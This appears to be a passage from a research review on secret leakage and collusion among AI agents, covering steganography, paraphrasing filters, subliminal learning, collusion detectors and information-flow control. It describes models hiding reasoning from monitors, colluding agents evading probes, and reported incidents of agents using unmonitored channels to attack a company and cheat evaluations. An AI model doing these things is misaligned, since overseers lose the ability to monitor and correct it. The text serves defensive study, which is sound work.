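Some pairs differed noticeably. The replies from two runs, one with the value 63000 and the other with 75267, differed in length by about 100 characters. But in a separate check, 16% of the recorded events changed when the researchers repeated a run with nothing altered, because of small rounding differences in the computation. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that a proper test would need repeated runs or a random order.

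### Facts that are supposed to affect the choice

Unlike a PIN, some private facts should affect what an agent does, and an observer may be able to infer them without studying the model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, using agents that remember facts about a user and deal with outsiders on the user's behalf.

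In one of their examples, an outsider asks for restaurant suggestions without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests vegetarian places. That could be a coincidence. If the agent also picks vegetarian food when the outsider asks it to arrange catering, it becomes more likely that the user is vegetarian. The outsider keeps making ordinary requests, choosing each one to help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

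Li and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, rewarding correct facts and penalising wrong guesses. Their method scored 0.619 across four benchmarks, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. On a balanced subset, the method scored 0.003 from the first reply alone. The score rose to 0.651 after about 15 follow-up requests that each depended on the earlier answers, but only to 0.281 after a fixed sequence of about the same length. The method also worked on three commercial memory services, scoring 0.500 with at most three requests.

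Some replies may have stated the private fact openly, since that counts as evidence under this method, and a filter could catch those replies. Still, the results show why Ogundoyin and Ikram's finding of no accidental reconstruction in ordinary work is not conclusive.

### Whether a receiving agent would know enough

The studies assume very different kinds of knowledge.

| Study | What the observer knows about the sender | What it knows about the secret | What it receives |
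|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues, numbers | Which model it uses, with access for practice queries | Its length | Mostly lists of random numbers |
| Fairoze and colleagues, memories | The same | The 15 possible facts | Routine writing |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | The model's weights and roughly its prompt | Its format | About 20 lists of random numbers |
| Li and colleagues | A public description of its task | The kinds of fact that might matter | Answers to ordinary requests |

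The clinic's orchestrator might run on the same model as the records agent. To use Bhardwaj and colleagues' method on a message, it would also need a tool that could run the model under thousands of different prompts, a good approximation of the records agent's instructions, and a reason to try. An honest orchestrator has no such reason, and a developer can withhold the tool.

A person who obtains the clinic's logs is in a better position, because the scoring method needs only stored messages and could be applied long after the agents had finished. A decoder trained on one model can also partly work on another. One trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's two-digit secrets from 6.6 bits to 4.9, while one trained on Opus itself reduced it to 4.2. The person may therefore not need to know exactly which model wrote the messages.

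The clinic can remove most of the opportunity to leak the PIN by having an ordinary program generate any random numbers or identifiers it needs. It has no equally simple way to protect the diagnosis, because an orchestrator could notice that the records agent keeps choosing early slots for one patient and asking for a meal break during longer visits. In Li and colleagues' tests, defences that acted on individual replies left much of the private information recoverable. Stronger controls that kept track of earlier requests reduced the leak but made the agent less useful to the person it worked for.

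## Experiments with paraphrasing as a filter

A paraphraser could remove traces that other filters miss, such as the length and style of a reply. It would not help with a list of random numbers that omits only the secret, because a faithful rewrite has to keep the numbers. For ordinary text, researchers have measured how much hidden information survives a rewrite and how much useful work the rewrite spoils.

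### Three bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can learn to hide its reasoning from a monitor. After training on 2,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo could conceal a step of its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which raised the share of its answers that matched the user's political views from 54% to 80%.

They then tested six ways of hiding a random string of bits in a chatbot's answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each answer, and a decoder designed for that hiding method tried to recover the string. A colluding agent would likewise have to recover its partner's hidden message from a paraphrase. In a second version, called context-aware paraphrasing, the paraphraser also read the question and kept only what helped to answer it.

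The test covered 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost every method carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters of English). Only the methods that lowered answer quality the most carried more than 1 bit per answer.

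At 3 bits per kilobyte, two agents would need about 4.4 kilobytes of paraphrased text to pass on the clinic's 13.3-bit PIN. That is some 750 words, about the length of a single 1,000-token summary. A one-bit diagnosis would need a third of a kilobyte, or about 55 words. The answers in the experiment averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, so a single answer would have room for the diagnosis.

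The average also conceals how the bits arrive. Roger and Greenblatt assume that a hidden message of n bits either arrives intact, with probability f, or not at all. For long messages, their formula for the average information per answer is approximately

nf − h(f), where h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

A low average number of bits per answer protects the PIN less well than a short list of permitted messages. One method with 30-bit messages averaged 2 bits per answer after paraphrasing, even though it gave an ordinary answer whenever the hidden message would have looked suspicious. The formula then gives f ≈ 0.08, so the receiver would get the whole message, more than enough for a PIN, from about 8% of answers and nothing from the rest. The eight-slot format can carry 3 bits, but it limits the chance of guessing the PIN from one message to 0.08%, a hundred times less.

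The average is also not an upper limit, because it covers only the methods that Roger and Greenblatt tried. They thought their hand-built methods were probably better than anything the models of 2023 could devise, but that more advanced models might find stronger ones. They also excluded methods that exploit the weaknesses of a particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser to resist them.

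Choices of content are harder to remove than choices of wording, as Motwani and colleagues' theorem on ideal paraphrasing implies. If an answer explains an idea with an example, the choice of example can carry information, and the paraphraser may be unable to find another that works as well. Roger and Greenblatt expect this difficulty to last because they want the paraphraser to be a weaker model than the sender, so that it can't read a hidden message and preserve it.

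Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the choice of content survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by wording. They also found that telling the paraphraser what to look for cut the share of messages recovered intact by 58 to 72 percentage points. The clinic could give its paraphraser similar guidance without revealing the diagnosis, for example by telling it to delete any reason given for the choice of slot.

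### The cost to honest agents

Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of the worked answers to maths questions. On general instructions, it lowered the quality score by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt based this score on how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer. They expected larger drops in quality in tasks where the exact wording matters, such as poetry. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 Turbo added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the delay.

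The losses were much larger when agents had to build something together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which agents act as staff at a software company and write a program together. The agents made ten programs for each of five games under each condition.

| Paraphrasing | Passed | Partly worked | Failed |
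|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Simple | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Context-aware | 3 | 14 | 33 |

With 50 programs per condition, the fall from 15 passes to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 3 could easily be. Seven of the 11 passes lost under simple paraphrasing were for a single game, and the agents never produced a fully working poker game even without paraphrasing. The test was published in 2024, and current agents may handle reworded messages much better.

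Code may also be an unusually hard case. A paraphrase that renames a function can break a program, and Roger and Greenblatt point out that a paraphraser may need to understand the code deeply to judge which steps it can safely reorder. A message about an appointment has few such details. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drawbacks of simple paraphrasing are too great in realistic settings, and add that some covert channels still work after paraphrasing.

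Errors can also build up if a system paraphrases at every handover. In another experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, then answered factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite had to adopt a new style, such as a humorous one, so faithful paraphrasing would probably do less damage.

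### Exposing hidden content without removing it

A paraphraser can make a hidden message readable to an overseer while leaving the receiver just as well informed. Anwar and colleagues measure the difference between the two readers with what they call the steganographic gap. They choose a task and compare how well each reader does it with and without the message:

usable information = success with the message − success without it,

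steganographic gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the overseer.

Suppose the task is to say whether a patient has diabetes. If a message raises the orchestrator's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the overseer's from 50% to 55%, the usable information is 30 percentage points for the orchestrator and 5 for the overseer, so the gap is 25 points.

In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the same model was both sender and receiver, writing out its reasoning and then using it. They trained this model to reason about a coin-flipping puzzle in private terms. The reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points. It raised accuracy by 37 points for an overseer that had learned half of the private terms, and by only about 4 points for one that had learned none.

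They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to paraphrase the reasoning. They rewarded it for shrinking the gap and penalised it for changing the receiver's answer. The resulting paraphraser substantially increased the information the overseer could use, preserved what the receiver could use, and nearly closed the gap. A paraphraser trained without the reward for shrinking the gap did not have this effect.

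Such a paraphraser would help a clinic that wants to catch colluding agents, and researchers also use paraphrasing to test for collusion. But the orchestrator would still learn as much about the diagnosis as before, in words that a monitor could now read too. For confidentiality, the clinic would instead need to train the paraphraser to reduce what the orchestrator can learn about the diagnosis without losing the information about the slot.

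A message can also have no gap and still disclose a secret. If the records agent writes "the patient has diabetes", the overseer and the orchestrator learn the same thing. Anwar and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a model summarised loan applications and then predicted the decisions from its own summaries. The decisions in the training data depended on the applicants' nationality, but the training penalised any explicit mention of it, and the model learned to convey the likely decision through the tone of its summaries. An ordinary model could read that tone as well as the trained one, and each predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly.

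The gap also depends on the task. In one test, readers of the same partly disguised text showed almost no gap when they had to solve a maths problem, but a large one when they had to detect whether the writer had mentioned being tested. An auditor who chooses the wrong task could therefore miss the hidden information.

### Subliminal learning

A paraphraser may also add information of its own. The evidence for this comes from subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment in four steps:

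1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it to love cats.
2. They collect its responses to unrelated requests.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on these responses, which means continuing its training on them.
4. They ask the student about subjects related to the trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts how they trained student models on number lists from a teacher model that preferred owls, after removing any output that referred to the trait. The students still chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through number lists.

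The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of the model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. The shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. If the numbers reflected a meaningful association, the noise should have weakened the shift.

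An accidental link can only affect a student that shares it. This would explain why *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student come from the same model. Such a link would also leave no suspicious meaning for a filter to detect.

### Faithful paraphrases from a biased model

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could transmit a preference through paraphrases that had to preserve the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. They discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less or contained words connected to the animal.

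They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher with no stated preference.

Two of the five preferences passed strongly from teacher to student. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the comparison student did, and the difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The effect was small for elephants (2.6 points) and wolves (2.1 points), and the 3.6-point difference for owls could have been due to chance.

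The preferences passed on about as strongly when the sentences insulted the animal. After training on faithful paraphrases of insults such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. When a teacher without the preference paraphrased the same insults, its students showed no significant change from the original model.

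*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the basic effect with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers. The effect may still depend on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its procedure, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the effect depends on LoRA.

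The paraphraser had read the preference in its instructions, and the preference affected rewrites that passed strict checks on meaning. But a PIN in the paraphraser's context might have a much weaker effect. The instructions told the teacher to let its love for the animal show in its answers, whereas a clinic would tell its paraphraser not to reveal the PIN. The student also needed thousands of examples to acquire a preference, which is much less specific than a four-digit number.

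### Attempts to filter the training data

If checking the meaning doesn't help, a developer might look for the data that most affects the student. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a behaviour. They applied the methods to number lists, using three small open models and three animals for each model.

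They ranked the data by these estimates and trained students on different tenths of it. If a ranking is good, the top tenth should produce most of the effect and the bottom tenth very little. When they ranked individual tokens, the best method worked at least partly for every model and animal. The difference between students trained on the top and bottom tenths ranged from 25% to 130% of the full effect of subliminal training.

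Ranking whole lists was unreliable. It worked fairly well for Qwen2.5-3B but hardly at all for Olmo-3-7B, except when the animal was a dog. The signal may sit in a few tokens scattered over many lists, so averaging over a list would hide it. Looking for the tokens where teachers with different preferences would write different things gave the strongest results overall for individual tokens. But this requires access to several such teachers, and a developer who receives suspicious data is unlikely to have it.

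Data attribution also needs a model that has already acquired the preference and questions about that preference, so it can't screen for unknown traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same limitation in other attempts to locate or block subliminal learning. Even a developer who knows the teacher's trait could miss its effect on the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes become more likely to show a related trait.

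### Training on messages and reading them

The students in these experiments trained on the text, which changed their weights and therefore their behaviour in every later conversation. An orchestrator normally only reads the records agent's messages, which can affect its output while they are in its context but do not change its weights. Subliminal learning becomes a concern for the clinic if someone later trains a model on the agents' logs, which could happen long after the appointments.

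Reading alone may also spread a bias. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias in a small open model could reach other agents that only read messages, though it weakened along a chain of six agents. However, control messages about random numbers also shifted the agents' answers.

### What the paraphraser should read

The clinic should keep the patient's file away from the paraphraser, whether the receiver reads the messages or trains on them. The data-processing inequality doesn't cover a filter that has read the secret, and the results from Gisler and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a model's faithful paraphrases can reflect what it has read.

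Their comparison students show that a paraphraser without a preference doesn't introduce one. The original sentences did not come from a biased sender, so the experiment didn't test whether such a paraphraser would remove a preference from a biased sender's text. It might, since Hadley and Gultepe report that just shuffling the numbers in a list destroys the subliminal signal.

The clinic could run the paraphraser as a separate model whose context contains only the message and the paraphrasing instructions. It should not ask the records agent to paraphrase its own reply, because that agent has read the whole file. A context-aware paraphraser could also receive the orchestrator's question as background if the question contains nothing secret.

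The paraphraser should also start afresh with each message. If its context still contains a diagnosis it removed from one message, the diagnosis could affect how it rewrites the next. But the filter also needs to track what several messages reveal together. The clinic could give that job to a separate judge that reads only the paraphrased messages, so that the judge's decisions can't depend on anything the paraphraser has removed.

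## Experiments on detecting collusion between agents

A paraphraser rewrites every message, even if it contains nothing hidden. If the clinic could tell when its agents were colluding, it could stop those agents and leave honest messages alone. Several studies from 2026 test ways of detecting collusion.

### Three forms of collusion

Denamganaï distinguishes three forms of collusion. Agents can agree openly, for example by settling on a price in their messages. They can use a private code to hide instructions to each other in ordinary-looking messages. Or they can act on shared incentives alone, with no sign of collusion in their messages.

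A message filter could affect the first two. A judge can recognise and block an open agreement, while a paraphraser or a short list of permitted messages can limit a code.

When agents collude only because they share incentives, a message filter has nothing to remove. For example, two sellers whose bonuses depend on their combined profit both have a reason to keep prices high, even if they never communicate. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which pricing agents settled on unusually high prices without being told to collude.

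Rose and colleagues would call behaviour like this coordination, not collusion, unless the agents had communicated. Ideally, their definition of collusion would also require that the messages changed what the agents did. Checking that means rerunning the agents without the messages, which isn't always possible, so Rose and colleagues accept a correlation between communication and harmful action. The stricter definition matters more for filters, because a filter can only prevent collusion that depends on messages.

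### The same message for a partner and an outsider

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested a way to detect private codes in a simulated auction. Three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten rounds. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. Two of the sellers were a possible colluding pair, made up of a partner and a speaker whose messages came from a script. The experiment had ten markets in each of five conditions.

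The test checks whether the partner reacts to the exact wording of the speaker's message more than an outsider would. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model that gets the partner's role and the public history of the market, but not the partner's private instructions or notes. It can respond to a message's plain meaning, but not to a code it doesn't know.

Denamganaï took prompts that the partner had received during the auction and ran them again for both agents, five times with the original message and five times with a paraphrase. Each reply counted as raising, holding, lowering or withdrawing the seller's price. Let p_L(a | z) be the probability that listener L takes action a after message z, and let z′ be the paraphrase. The listener's sensitivity to wording is

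W(L) = average over rounds of ½ Σₐ |p_L(a | z) − p_L(a | z′)|.

It is 0 if the rewording makes no difference and 1 if it changes the listener's choice completely. The gap is

gap = W(partner) − W(outsider).

Two sets of five replies to the same message will differ a little by chance, so Denamganaï ran the original message a second time and subtracted the difference between the two sets.

For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored each market for collusion by reading either the speaker's messages or all the sellers' messages. The last two columns show how many of the ten markets it flagged.

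| Condition | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged from speaker's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared reward, speaker states its intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
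| Code and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 |

The last two rows cover different rounds of the same ten markets. The partner followed the code in 74% of the rounds where the speaker's words agreed with it and in 57% of the rounds where they didn't.

The gap was large whenever the pair had a code and close to zero otherwise. The gap came from the partner, since rewording the messages had almost no effect on the outsider. The outsider did react slightly when the speaker openly stated an intention, so it wasn't simply ignoring the messages. In the shared-reward markets, the pair had a private agreement but no code, and the gap stayed near zero. The test therefore detects the use of a code but misses collusion through incentives.

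The monitor that read only the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. It had little chance of detecting the code, because the script produced the same mix of messages with and without it. The monitor that read everyone's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion and never named the colluding pair. Those nine may not have been false alarms, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices, which a competition regulator might also object to.

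The test can't detect a code carried by meaning. If both listeners respond only to what a message means, a faithful paraphrase changes neither one's behaviour, so the gap is zero even if the pair is colluding. For example, a records agent could signal a diagnosis through its choice of slot and still pass. The test detects only codes that paraphrasing destroys, so a clinic that already paraphrases every message would gain little extra protection from it, though it could learn that its agents were trying to collude.

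The test also depends on the partner acting on the code. An orchestrator that decoded a diagnosis and only saved it would show no gap. The steganographic gap suits that case better because it measures what a reader could learn from a message.

Denamganaï's colluders were easy to detect because the partner's instructions explained the code and neither agent knew about the test. Agents that expected the test could authenticate their messages, so that the partner would ignore an altered one. The outsider might also share a convention that came from the model's weights, which would shrink the gap, though using an outsider from another provider could help. The test needs only stored prompts and a way to rerun them, so a clinic could use it without access to the model's weights.

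### Detectors that read internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can look for collusion in that activity instead of in the messages. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark for this, NARCBench, first posted in April 2026. In its main scenarios, four agents form a committee, discuss a case for three rounds and choose between two options. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and plan their approach beforehand in a private channel.

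The detectors use a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones by their internal activity. The researchers combine the four agents' scores into one score for the run, for example by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

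Probes for all four models reached 1.00 on the committee scenarios. Rose and colleagues then applied them, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one player signals to another through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. Results were less consistent on six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing. The best average with Llama-3.1-70B was 0.93. However, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion.

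Language-model judges had trouble telling which blackjack games involved collusion. The test had 20 games with collusion, each with a new code invented by the colluders, and 20 without.

| Judge and what it was given | Collusion caught | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a general request | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, a description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a general request | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
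| Claude Sonnet 5, a description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples from the committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples of similar signalling | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A capable judge could therefore detect these codes from text alone, but only if the developer knew what kind of signalling to expect. The committee examples give the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes were trained on the same scenarios.

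Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used the same benchmark but translated the agents' internal activity into words. For each layer, their method lists the ten words a model is most disposed to output, whether or not it later outputs them. They read these lists from DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent replied. For 86 of 100 colluders, the lists included a word connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When the same agents read the same discussion with honest instructions, the lists included such a word for 33 of 100.

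Words of remorse, such as "regret", separated the two groups best, appearing for 51 colluders and three honest agents. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared a telling concept that neither of the other agents had. In four of the 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a concept.

The difference may be smaller with new agents, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the telling words from these colluders' lists. An honest committee member criticising the evidence could also use some of the words, such as "wrong", "biased" and "unfair".

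The blackjack experiment gives stronger evidence that the internal concepts matter. The researchers swapped the receiving player's internal concepts of a favourable and an unfavourable signal. The receiver then read 57% of unfavourable signals as favourable, compared with 2% before the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Its average AUROC on the committees was 0.921, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on examples, and both methods were nearly perfect on blackjack. On the six other kinds of work, the detector scored 0.519, close to chance. The agents in those tasks had different roles, so honest pairs also shared concepts that the others lacked. The clinic would probably have the same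 problem, since its records agent and orchestrator do different jobs.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Some systems let one agent pass part of its internal state directly to another without turning it into words. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites one such system that used 50% to 80% fewer tokens than agents communicating in text. A text filter never receives these messages, so it can't read or paraphrase them.

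The monitor that Kaur and colleagues proposed in August 2026 makes three checks:

1. Does the transmitted state look unusual compared with ordinary ones?
2. Did it move the receiver towards a harmful action?
3. Does it contain internal features that are rare or absent in ordinary communication?

In simulated auctions where some bidders secretly kept their bids low, the average AUROC for detecting collusion was 0.993 when sender and receiver ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. The positive cases also included collusion in ordinary text.

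The second check contributed much of the detection performance. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, it separated collusion from honest bidding perfectly on its own, while each of the other checks scored between 0.5 and 0.67. But it needs a matching run in which the suspicious state is missing or replaced by a neutral one. The experiment supplied such a run for every case, but a real system would have to create these runs.

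Kaur and colleagues also designed the hidden signal in advance to encourage low bids and told the receiver to expect a private state and infer its intent. The experiment doesn't test whether agents would develop such a signal themselves. The clinic can close this channel by allowing its agents to communicate only in text.

### Three pitfalls in testing detectors

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) challenged the near-perfect scores for probes. Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's scenarios and 1,476 code reviews, and identified three pitfalls in how researchers had tested collusion detectors.

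Tests of collusion detectors can suffer from *outcome leakage*. If a test counts only successful collusion and scores each run after the vote, the result of the vote reveals which runs count as collusion. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model. When runs were scored before the vote, the rule had no vote to check, and the AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring every attempt, including those that fail, before the outcome.

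NARCBench reportedly scored its committees after the vote, but the revised paper by Rose and colleagues is unclear on this point. One appendix describes reading the agents' activity during the three rounds of discussion, while another describes reading it at the final recommendation. Rose and colleagues discarded attempts in which either colluder voted against the outcome they were meant to produce.

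A detector may also respond to an instruction to collude instead of the agent's decision to follow it. In earlier tests, every colluder had secret instructions to collude and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. The NARCBench probe couldn't separate these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, which looks for agents whose internal activity differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

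A new probe, trained on refusers as well, separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instructions and private messages and had the model process the same public messages again, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never seen this kind of input in training. But the probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had the instructions but never acted on them.

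The J-space study has the same weakness. Its colluders and honest agents had different instructions, so the difference between 86 and 33 could reflect what the agents had read as much as what they had decided to do. The auction test is less affected by this problem because it measures a change in the partner's behaviour and includes pairs with a private agreement but no code.

Mohsin and Rahman call the third pitfall the *public-record ceiling*. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. They built a classifier that was given the option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. Their best probe caught 86%. The public messages contained little evidence of collusion, so the text monitors' low scores don't show that the monitors were bad at detecting it. A better judge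 placed between the agents would have had the same problem.

Probes may still detect something other than the secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman gave another group of agents identical prompts that let them choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to separate those who did from those who refused. Without the secret instructions, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.73. But it is a weak monitor. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help.

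They also trained some copies of the model to collude, rather than telling them to in a prompt. The best probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold set in the earlier tests, it flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained copies and 28% of runs with the original model. The clinic would have to reset the threshold using its own honest traffic.

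Agents can also make themselves harder to detect. In another test, the share of collusion attempts the monitor caught fell from 87% to 71% when the agents knew about it, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the threshold reversed much of this drop.

### Collusion without instructions

Most of the colluding agents in these studies were instructed to collude, and most of the rest had learned the goal in training or accepted an invitation. The figures describe what monitors detect or miss once collusion is under way, so the clinic can't use them to estimate how likely its own agents are to collude. Even in the test where agents could choose whether to collude, and 1,802 joined while 560 refused, the prompt supplied both the plan and the motive, and every agent ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

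Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents with no such instructions. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending each other enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusion, such as accepting work it couldn't verify. A judge found that the agents had put the collusion into words in only two of those rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or shown poor judgement.

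Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on a published set of episodes from the same line of research. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. The two studies differ on how much colluding agents reveal in text, but in both, probes trained on agents instructed to collude transferred poorly.

Agents have also coordinated against their developers' wishes outside experiments on collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unmonitored message board during an evaluation meant to be isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation, also through an unmonitored channel. A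 filter on the agents' intended channels would not have received any of those messages.

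## Designs that limit what each agent reads

The filters and detectors described so far act after the sending agent has read the secret. Information-flow control, which security researchers developed for conventional programs in the 1970s, instead labels the data. Ordinary software then uses the labels to decide which agent may read an item and where anything made from it may go.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

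Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the approach a mathematical form. Each piece of data has a label, and some labels are stricter than others. The labels form a lattice, so any two have a join, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data may flow only to a place whose label is at least as strict as the data's.

The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed one in which each label lists everyone who may read the data. The join of two labels lists only the people who appear on both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

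Labels can also record trust by listing everyone who could have written the data. The join merges these lists, because anyone who could alter either document could influence the summary. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) trace the two kinds of protection to two classic security models. The Bell–LaPadula model protects confidentiality by keeping sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to read it. The Biba model protects integrity by keeping untrusted data from influencing actions that need trusted data. In the patient's file, the PIN is secret but trustworthy, while a line that a stranger added through the web form is untrustworthy and may not be secret.

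### Why labels accumulate

In an ordinary program, software can track each value from one variable to the next. If the program builds a message from the patient's free times without using the diagnosis, the message needs only the label of the free times.

A language model doesn't allow this, because every token in the context can affect the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries all the labels of the input. If the items in the context have labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, then

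label of the output = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

An agent's output joins the context for the next step, so the label can only become stricter. Once an agent has read one confidential file and one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as both confidential and untrusted. At the clinic, a records agent that opens the whole file can no longer send the scheduler anything, even the appointment slot.

Costa and colleagues measured how much work this rule prevents. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. Without label checks or attacks, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the chat tasks. Those rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0% when the researchers tracked labels this way and enforced rules based on them.

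### A planner that doesn't read and a reader that doesn't act

Splitting the work between two models can keep the labels from accumulating. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a planner that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reader that sees the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores each of the reader's results in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

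Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, sent to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the software stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise that variable, and the software stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner tells the software to send the second variable to the colleague, and the software fills in the text.

A hostile instruction in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the planner call a different tool, because the planner never reads it.

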